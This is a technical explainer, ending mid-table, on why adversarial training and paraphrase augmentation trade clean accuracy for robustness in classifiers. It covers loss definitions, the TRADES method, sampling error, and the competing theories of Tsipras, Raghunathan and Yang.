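# The Trade-off Between Clean Accuracy and Robustness in Paraphrase Augmentation and Adversarial Training

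## What is measured, and how the two kinds of training work

A text classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to label new texts, for instance by marking a film review "positive" or "negative". It can label a review correctly and then fail on the same review after someone swaps a few words for synonyms. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found that an ordinarily trained classifier labelled only 8% of film reviews correctly when an attacker could choose the synonyms.

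Paraphrase augmentation adds automatically reworded copies of the training examples, with their original labels, to the training set. Adversarial training searches for the changes to each input that increase the model's error most, trains on the changed inputs, and repeats the search as the model learns. Both methods usually raise accuracy on altered inputs. Accuracy on unaltered inputs often falls a little but sometimes rises, and researchers disagree about why.

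### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs a model gets right, and clean error is the remainder. The theory uses a more general quantity, the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the correct answer. For a model $f$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$, the expected loss is

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\,]$$

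where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the examples the model might meet. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the clean error.

Robustness needs one more ingredient, a set $T(x)$ of allowed variants of each input. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the robust loss as

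$$L_{\text{robust}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\max_{x' \in T(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\,]$$

With the same 0-or-1 loss, robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model is right on every variant in the set $T(x)$. This definition makes sense only if the changes are label-preserving, meaning that they leave the correct answer unchanged. Raghunathan and colleagues' examples include synonym replacement and small rotations of a picture. In image research, $T(x)$ is usually the set of pictures in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$.

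An input's set of allowed variants normally includes the unaltered input, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into clean error and "boundary error", which counts inputs that the model gets right when unaltered but wrong under some allowed change.

For text, nobody can check the whole set. Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10<sup>31</sup> synonym combinations per film review in their data. Most studies therefore run a particular attack and report accuracy under it. That figure is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find failures that this one missed.

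### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

A softer measure is the average accuracy over variants, and the two can differ a great deal. Take an invented test of ten questions, each with three rewordings:

| Number of questions | Original wording | Rewordings right, per question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | right | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | wrong | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | wrong | 1 of 3 |

Clean accuracy is 80%, or 8 of 10 questions. Accuracy on the rewordings is also 80%, or 24 of 30. But the model answers only five questions correctly in every wording, so worst-case accuracy is 50%. The 30-point difference between clean and worst-case accuracy is the boundary error. It comes from three questions that the model answers correctly in their original wording but gets wrong in at least one rewording.

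Real models show the same pattern. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on reworded questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 76.3% right in the original wording and 73.7% on average over all wordings, but only 58.5% in every wording. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, scored 16.9% both with its answers to the original questions and with its majority answers across wordings. But the two answers received different grades on 23% of the questions, and the gains and losses cancelled out. Worst-case accuracy also depends on how many rewordings the testers try, since each extra one is another chance to fail. Two worst-case figures can therefore be compared only if they come from comparable sets of rewordings.

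### How researchers make variants

Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, did this with English–French translation systems. They sampled translations at random instead of always taking the most likely one, because they found that the diversity of the paraphrases mattered. Because back-translation gives little control over which words survive, they used a different method for topic classification, where a few keywords may settle the label. That method replaces only the uninformative words.

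A dedicated paraphrase model offers more control. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained one on more than 50 million back-translated sentence pairs. The network takes a sentence and a target grammatical structure and writes a paraphrase in that structure. Its paraphrases mostly changed the syntax, while plain back-translation mostly replaced words.

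More recent work tends to generate paraphrases by prompting a general language model. The experiments in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for either one paraphrase at a time or many at once. Checking the paraphrases takes more care than writing the prompt. Faghih and colleagues threw out candidates that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since those barely test anything. They then used one language model to judge whether both versions asked for the same information, and a second to check that each version logically implied the other. Human annotators read about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases that the two questions asked the same thing. In a multiple-choice test, even a faithful paraphrase can stop fitting the answer options, so the pipeline in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026)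 checks the options separately.

Synonym swaps replace individual words. Jia and colleagues built on an earlier scheme that takes a word's eight nearest neighbours among word vectors designed to keep antonyms far apart, then drops any swap that makes the sentence much less probable according to a language model. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024) describes cruder methods that insert, delete or replace single characters.

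### Three ways to train on variants

The simplest method is to add the variants to the training data. The researcher generates them once, before training, gives each the label of its original and trains on the enlarged set as usual. The variants are not chosen to target the model's weaknesses, so the model may already handle many of them, and a handful is a tiny sample of the 10<sup>31</sup> possible variants. In the film-review experiments of Jia and colleagues, augmentation raised accuracy under attack from 8% to 35%, and training against a bound on the worst case raised it to 75%.

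A consistency penalty leaves the label out of it and compares the model's outputs with each other:

$$L(\theta) = \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\, D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

Here $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, $x'$ is a variant, and $D$ is a divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement is penalised. *Improving Zero and Few-Shot Abstractive Summarization with Intermediate Fine-tuning and Data Augmentation* (2020) applies this form to documents translated into another language and back. Xie and colleagues computed the penalty on unlabelled texts, which is possible because it does not include $y$. In both cases, the training step treats the prediction on the original as fixed and adjusts only the prediction on the variant.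 If the model is wrong about the original, the penalty therefore pushes its prediction on the variant towards the same mistake.

Adversarial training minimises the robust loss itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big]$$

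where $\delta$ is a change to the input and $S$ the set of allowed changes. A typical training step on images runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of examples and shift each input by a small random amount.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest, and move the input a short way along it.
3. If the input has left the allowed set, bring it back to the nearest allowed point. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
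4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the inputs that result, then go on to the next batch.

Steps 1 to 3 are the inner search, or "adversary", and step 4 is the outer update. An adversary is stronger if its allowed set is larger or its search more thorough. The repeated search makes adversarial training slow, typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training according to Zhang and colleagues.

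Step 2 is hard to apply to text because a word can't be moved a short way from "best" towards "better". Researchers have found three ways round this. They can search through lists of synonyms, as a word-substitution attack does. They can apply the gradient steps to the vectors that represent words inside the model, as the algorithm FreeLB does, though the altered vectors may not correspond to any real text. Or they can calculate an upper bound on the loss instead of searching. Jia and colleagues did this by drawing a box around the vectors of all the allowed substitutes for each word and computing the highest and lowest values each layer of the network could take. If the upper bound is low enough, no combination of the allowed substitutes can change the model's answer.

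### The weight between the two aims

Nearly all these methods have a setting that trades one aim against the other. Jia and colleagues train on $(1-\kappa)$ times the ordinary loss plus $\kappa$ times the worst-case bound, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds to the ordinary loss a consistency penalty computed on the worst variant the inner search can find. They varied the weight on that penalty and measured both accuracies on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

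| Weight on the penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The trade-off worsens as the weight increases. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points, while raising it from 4 to 5 added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. A reported loss in clean accuracy therefore depends as much on the chosen weight and the task as on the method.

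### Percentage points and sampling error

Studies give these losses in percentage points. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 89% is one point, although it also means a tenth more errors. Many of the losses reported for text are smaller than one point, so they may not be real.

A test set is a sample of the inputs a model might meet, and another sample would have given a somewhat different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for this sampling error. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent test examples it is

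$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a range of 1.96 times $SE$ on either side is the 95% confidence interval. At 90% accuracy on 1,000 examples, $SE$ is 0.95 points and the interval runs 1.9 points each way. With 10,000 examples it narrows to 0.6. The GPT-4.1 score of 76.3% on TruthfulQA comes from 405 questions, so it carries a margin of about four points.

A loss is a difference between two accuracies, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, the error of the difference is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, which for two models near 90% on 1,000 examples gives a margin of 2.6 points. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question when both have taken the same test, because they tend to find the same questions hard and that shared part of the error drops out:

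$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

with $r$ the correlation between their scores. At a correlation of 0.5 the margin shrinks to 1.9 points. Getting it down to one point would take about 3,500 test examples.

Several rewordings of one question are not independent examples. A test of 100 questions in ten wordings each holds less information than a test of 1,000 separate questions, so the simple formula, which treats every wording as independent, overstates the test's precision. Miller's closest example is MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Accounting for this grouping raised the sampling error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. None of these formulas covers the variation between training runs. The same method with a different random start yields a slightly different model, and measuring that difference requires repeating the training.

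### Four explanations and their predictions

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the two inherently conflict because an adversary can manipulate some of the cues that best predict the label, and a model that ignores those cues loses accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues hold instead that a model good at both exists, but training on limited data fails to find it. A third explanation is that some variants no longer match their labels, so the model learns wrong answers. A fourth view is that accuracy need not fall, since on language tasks small perturbations can reduce overfitting and so raise clean accuracy.

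| Explanation | More training data | Cleaner variants | Stronger adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict by nature | loss remains | no help | loss grows |
| Limited data and training methods | loss shrinks towards zero | loss can remain even with perfect labels | loss may grow, but more data or better methods reduce it |
| Faulty variants | loss remains if the share of faulty variants does | loss disappears | loss grows if the search reaches more faulty variants |
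| Perturbation as a help to learning | gain shrinks | little effect where the perturbations are not text | gain fades and may turn into a loss |

Adding more data best distinguishes the first two accounts. Strengthening the adversary distinguishes the accounts poorly, because nearly all of them allow the loss of clean accuracy to grow. Under the faulty-variant account, this loss should grow because the inner search looks for inputs on which the model's answer disagrees with the given label. The search can therefore select a variant whose correct answer has changed, even when the model answers it correctly.

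## The view that robustness and accuracy conflict by nature

Tsipras and colleagues support this view by proving that no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust on an artificial classification task. If real tasks resemble this one, a loss of clean accuracy need not indicate poor training or too little data.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In this task the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input is a list of $d+1$ numbers, called features. The first feature matches the label with probability $p$. The others follow a bell curve with variance 1, whose mean $\eta y$ leans very slightly towards the label:

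$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

Take $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so its sign is wrong only when noise moves it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong label. A classifier that outputs the sign of the average is right on about 99.9% of unaltered inputs, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

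Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is twice $\eta$ but small compared with each weak feature's natural spread of 1. Subtracting 0.06 from the weak features of a positive input moves their average from about 0.03 to about $-0.03$, which is typical of a negative input. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

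Tsipras and colleagues show that ordinary training leads to the first kind of classifier and adversarial training to the second. Their proof is for a support vector machine, which classifies by a weighted sum of the features, and requires a slightly larger $\eta$ (0.04 for this $d$). Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the adversarial loss gives accuracy $p$ on both. Under attack, each weak feature points to the wrong class on average, so any weight on it raises the adversarial loss.

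### The theorem

Combining the strong and weak features more cleverly does not remove the conflict. If a classifier's clean error is at most $\delta$, and the adversary can change each feature by $2\eta$ or more, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19, which gives these limits:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
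| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The proof rests on two kinds of input that no classifier can tell apart. Out of 1,000 inputs, the strong feature matches the label in 950 and contradicts it in 50. When the adversary shifts the weak features of a positive input from the 950, the strong feature still indicates "positive", but the weak features look exactly like those of a negative input. The altered input is then indistinguishable from an unaltered negative input from the 50. A classifier that correctly labels some share of these altered inputs "positive" must therefore mislabel the same share of the unaltered negative ones.

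A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes ten errors in 1,000. It is most robust if all ten are among the 50, which is an error rate of 20% on that group. It then gets 20% of the 950 right after the adversary alters them, or 190. It gets none of the altered 50 right, because they look like unaltered inputs that it correctly assigns to the opposite class. The total is 190 in 1,000, or 19%.

This argument does not depend on how the classifier learned. It applies even to one built with complete knowledge of the distribution, the most that unlimited data could provide. The most accurate classifier uses the weak features because they carry real information about the label, and more data would only confirm this. In the image experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, the loss of clean accuracy also appeared with large training sets rather than small ones. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers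 Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) contains a similar theorem for a simplified version of the network behind language models. When the data come from overlapping bell-shaped distributions, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in a special case where there is no loss.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the contrast between strong and weak features into general definitions. For them a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

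$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is positively correlated with the label on clean inputs but loses that positive correlation under attack. In the worked example, an attack lowers the strong feature's correlation with the label from 0.90 to 0.84 and a weak feature's from 0.03 to $-0.03$. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two features, because both lower the loss.

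Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain useful non-robust features by building a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to people. They changed each CIFAR-10 picture slightly so that an ordinarily trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. For example, a picture that still showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of the original test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Traces of robust features may have helped a little, so in a second version every picture of a given class got the same wrong target. The visible features were then consistently paired with the wrong class, but the network still reached 43.7%.

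Non-robust features therefore do predict the labels of real pictures. But a robust model must lose accuracy only if the non-robust features hold information about the label that the robust ones lack. This is the case in the artificial task, where the robust feature alone gives at most 95% accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe another task with non-robust features, in which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier that ordinary training misses.

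Two experiments by Tsipras and colleagues suggest that real data can behave like that task. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6% and raised robust accuracy from zero to 41.9%. When they left half of the images in each batch unaltered, clean accuracy rose to 84.7% but robust accuracy fell to 37.6%. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens, using only the pixels that correlated best with the label. This classifier was robust without adversarial training, but adding pixels with weaker correlations raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robust accuracy.

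### Error near the decision boundary

The boundary error of Zhang and colleagues takes its name from the decision boundary, the line or surface where a model's answer switches from one label to the other. Their split of robust error holds for every model:

$$R_{\text{robust}}(f) = R_{\text{clean}}(f) + R_{\text{boundary}}(f)$$

In the worked example, the averaging classifier has a clean error of 0.1% and a boundary error of 99.7%, while the strong-feature classifier has a clean error of 5% and a boundary error of zero. The equation holds for all models, so it is not by itself evidence of a conflict. Accuracy and robustness conflict only where lowering one of the two errors raises the other.

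Zhang and colleagues give an example in which robustness and accuracy conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in stripes of width $\varepsilon$ whose labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but a change of $\varepsilon$ can move any input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, and changing the input does not affect its prediction, so its clean and robust errors are both 50%. The example has a weakness, because moving an input into the next stripe also changes its correct label. Real image classes are much further apart than the size of the changes researchers usually allow.

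The decomposition also leads to a training loss. Let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign is the model's answer. A count of errors has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient methods cannot minimize it. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth, decreasing function $\phi$, such as the logistic loss, that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative.

For clean error they use $\phi(f(x)\,y)$, which is large when the score and the label have opposite signs. For boundary error, they consider an allowed variant $x'$ that changes the model's answer. The scores $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ then have opposite signs, their product is negative, and $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$ is at least 1. The average of its highest value over the allowed variants can therefore never be less than the boundary error. Adding the two terms gives the TRADES loss:

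$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\,\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

With more than two classes, the second term becomes a consistency penalty with weight $1/\lambda$. This weight ranged from 0.1 to 5 in the CIFAR-10 results above. In the striped example, a very small weight produces the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very large weight produces the one that always predicts "positive".

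The adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues has no separate loss term for clean error. On CIFAR-10, it reached 87.3% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy, while TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.6% and 49.1% under the same type of attack. TRADES improved both figures, so at least some of the clean accuracy lost with the older method was avoidable, even if the data impose some trade-off.

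### What the weak features could be in text

The proofs concern lists of numbers and apply to language only by analogy. The obvious counterpart of a weak feature is a word choice that correlates with the label but that a writer could change without changing the meaning. Suppose favourable reviewers write "film" slightly more often than "movie". A classifier that adds up hundreds of such preferences gains clean accuracy, but an attacker with a list of synonyms can swap the words to make it misclassify a review.

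Researchers have found such cues in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that for many sentence pairs the second sentence alone reveals the label, because the crowd workers who wrote it had habits such as using negation for contradictions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that "nobody is" occurred only in contradictions and that "a human" was a strong sign that the second sentence followed from the first. Replacing "a human" with "a person" would remove that cue without changing the correct label.

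*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that all such simple correlations in complex language tasks are spurious. If that is right, some of the clean accuracy that a robust model loses would not have carried over to text written under other conditions.

The analogy is loose because the theorem requires an adversary who can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. A synonym swap may remove a cue without supplying the opposite one, so the limit of $p\delta/(1-p)$ does not carry over to text.

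*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) comes close to a direct test. The researchers gave all the words in a synonym cluster the same code before the text reached the model, which removed any information about which synonym the writer had chosen. They otherwise trained the model in the ordinary way. On film reviews, the clean accuracy of the language model BERT fell from 92.3% to 89.5%, while its accuracy under one synonym attack rose from 40.7% to 89.3%. A smaller network fell from 88.7% to 86.8% on clean reviews and rose from 4.4% to 71.1% under the same attack. One would expect this pattern if word choice were a useful but non-robust feature. But the clusters may also have merged words that differ in meaning, in which case part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from discarding robust information.

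In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, however, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) showed that a large gain in robustness can come with almost no loss of clean accuracy. They aimed to filter out non-robust features by adding a layer to BERT that compresses its internal representation of a text and keeps mainly what helps predict the label. Clean accuracy on film reviews stayed at 91.5%, while accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 0.8% to 52.2%. On news articles, clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points, while accuracy under attack rose from 9.1% to 68.6%. A conflict might still appear closer to full robustness, since the filtered model's accuracy on reviews was nearly 40 points lower under attack than on clean text.

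### Is the conflict built into the example?

Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a distribution for which no classifier is both robust and very accurate. In that distribution, the adversary can alter a positive input so that someone who knew the distribution exactly would almost always judge it to be negative, since 10,000 weak features outweigh one strong one. People looking at an altered photograph, by contrast, usually see no change. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) rejects the idea that no robust classifier exists for images, because humans appear to be robust classifiers.

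Tsipras and colleagues answer that humans score lower than models on some image tests, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even where a perfect classifier exists, today's best models may still get their accuracy from such features, and would lose some of it if robust training removed them. This second answer is plausible, but it makes the weaker claim that the conflict comes from the models rather than the task, so a better model could avoid it. Their abstract also became more cautious. The version presented at a 2019 conference says that an inherent tension "exists", while a later version says that it "may exist".

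Nakkiran shows how a trade-off can come from the model alone. In his example, each of many features is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 51% of the time, and the adversary can change each one by up to 0.5. Adding up the features gives a very accurate classifier that the adversary easily defeats, and no other linear classifier is highly robust either. But rounding each feature to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding removes the adversary's changes. In a second example, a robust classifier exists but needs exponentially more computation than an accurate one. Rounding would not help in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the weak features vary continuously and the adversary's changes can't be distinguished from their natural variation.

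Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove a more general result for classifiers of unlimited flexibility. The distance between the decision boundaries of the best clean and best robust classifiers is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ if the clean boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. They describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as being about linear classifiers, although it covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues require the data to vary smoothly in every direction, while the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' example takes only two values. In the smooth case, the bound also grows with the number of features, so it would be a weak guarantee for data with 10,000 features.

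Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the model. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and an attacker can disturb one by making small changes to many others. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced the overlap, which leaves room for fewer features. They had only indirect evidence of the same effect in a standard image network. If superposition is the main cause, a larger network should lose less clean accuracy for the same robustness, whereas a larger network would not help in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

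## The view that limited data and training methods cause the loss

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply when every variant has the right label and some model gets every input right, altered or not. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that training on such variants can still raise clean error, even though correct variants only rule out models that react to irrelevant changes. In their account, many models fit the training data, and the training method produces the wrong one.

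### How correct variants can raise clean error

The proof concerns linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. The model has more weights than the training examples can determine, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Training produces the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Similarly, many different parameter settings of a large neural network fit the training data almost perfectly, and which one results depends on the training method.

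The smallest case has three features with true weights 1, 0 and 1, though the third weight could take any value. The only training example is $(0,0,1)$, and its correct answer is 1. It determines the third weight but carries no information about the first two, so training leaves them at 0. Augmentation then adds $(1,1,0)$, which counts as a label-preserving variant because its correct answer is also 1, from $1+0$. To fit it, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares sets each to ½. This moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1 but moves the second away from its true value of 0.

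Whether clean error rises depends on how much each feature varies among real inputs. In regression, clean error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer. If the features are uncorrelated, average zero and have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the first two axes, then

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \lambda_1(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + \lambda_2\,\theta_2^2$$

| Training data | First two weights | Clean error, variances 1 and 1 | Clean error, variances 1 and 4 |
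|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Original and variant | ½ and ½ | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The variant halves the error when the two features have equal variance. When the second feature has four times the variance of the first, the new mistake in its weight adds more error than the improvement in the first weight removes. The two effects cancel when the second feature has three times the variance of the first.

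The general theorem splits the unknown part of the true weights in two. Let $v$ be the part that the variants reveal and $w$ the part that stays unknown even with them. The fall in clean error is then

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta_{\text{original}}) - L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta_{\text{with variants}}) = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v$$

where $\Sigma$ is the table of the features' variances and covariances. The first term is the benefit of learning $v$, and it is never negative. The second can be negative, because errors that used to cancel no longer do. In the example $v$ is $(½, ½)$ and $w$ is $(½, -½)$. Before the variant arrived, the model lacked both parts, and in the second weight they cancelled to the correct value of zero. Afterwards it lacks only $w$, and nothing cancels the $-½$. With variances of 1 and 4 the two terms are 1.25 and $-1.5$, so clean error rises by 0.25.

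Raghunathan and colleagues derive conditions under which adding variants cannot raise clean error. One is that all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, which makes the second term zero. A single variant is also safe if it lies along one of the data's independent directions of variation, as $(1,0,0)$ does here. Clean error also cannot rise if the original examples and the variants together determine every weight, because $w$ is then zero. Adding $(1,-1,0)$ to the example would do this and bring clean error down to zero. The prediction that the loss disappears with enough data relies on this last condition.

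A second example shows how fitting correct variants can ruin the overall shape of the learned curve. The correct answers form a staircase, constant along each step and one higher on the next. Nearly all inputs lie at the front edge of a step, and these edge points form a straight line. Ordinary training picks the smoothest curve through the training points, which is that line, so its predictions stay nearly right even on steps beyond the training data. The variants shift inputs slightly along their own step, so the curve must now be flat at each training point. Beyond the last training point, the smoothest continuation is also flat, but the staircase keeps rising. In one version of this task, the ratio of clean error with variants to clean error without them grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

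Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that clean error can rise by a large amount only if the true function is much more complex than the one ordinary training finds. They give a similar example for training that minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the effect is not limited to training that minimises the sum of their squares. These results show that a loss of clean accuracy is not by itself evidence of bad labels or an unavoidable conflict, but they do not show that actual neural networks lose accuracy for the same reason.

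### How far apart image classes are

The argument so far assumes that an accurate and robust model exists. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence of such a model in four image datasets. They measured the distance between each training picture and the nearest training picture of a different class, where distance is the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. If two classes are more than twice the attack size apart, an adversary cannot turn pictures from both into the same picture.

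| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The figures leave out a few very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. Distances from test pictures to training pictures of another class were slightly larger.

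Yang and colleagues then prove that separation guarantees an accurate and robust classifier. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all its possible inputs, and define the score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest member of } \mathcal{X}^{(i)}}{r}$$

The classifier chooses the class with the lowest score. An unaltered input scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes its distance to any class by less than $r$, so each score changes by less than 1. The correct class's score stays below 1 and all the others stay above 1, so the classifier still chooses the correct class. The proof works because the scores change slowly near the data, a property known as local Lipschitzness, or local smoothness.

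Nobody can build this classifier, because it needs every possible member of each class. The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they may appear. No classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, yet a sample from that task would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, any two inputs will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is over 60 times the attack size of 0.06.

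Yang and colleagues reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in the artificial task overlap, since bell curves have no end points. That is true of the distribution, but a sample of ordinary size would not reveal it. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not guarantee perfect results on every possible picture, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none turn up in the test sets. They also trained networks on the test pictures themselves and reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A standard network can therefore represent a classifier that is accurate and robust on those 10,000 pictures, though the trained networks may only have memorised them.

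### Whether sentences are separated

Separation is harder to claim for text. "I would recommend this film" and "I wouldn't recommend this film" differ by one word and have opposite labels. If distance is the number of changed words, the classes are as close as two different texts can be, so no classifier could withstand an adversary allowed to change any one word.

Robustness research on text avoids this by limiting which words the adversary may use. If every allowed change preserves the label, no text can be a variant of both a positive and a negative review, because it would need both labels. A classifier that is right on every variant therefore exists by definition, and no distance needs to be measured. This guarantee holds only if every change on the list does preserve the label. If the list permits "decent" as a substitute for both "good" and "mediocre", a mildly favourable review and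 a mildly unfavourable one could turn into the same text.

The image measurements do not apply to embedding perturbations, because whether classes are separated in embedding space depends on the word vectors and the size of the perturbation. Vectors learned from ordinary text, for example, often place "good" and "bad" near each other because the two words occur in similar contexts.

### Robust models that fail on new images

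If an accurate and robust classifier exists for images, current training methods do not find it. Yang and colleagues trained networks in several ways and compared their results on training and test pictures. On CIFAR-10 they found:

| Training method | Clean accuracy, training | Clean accuracy, test | Accuracy under attack, training | Accuracy under attack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
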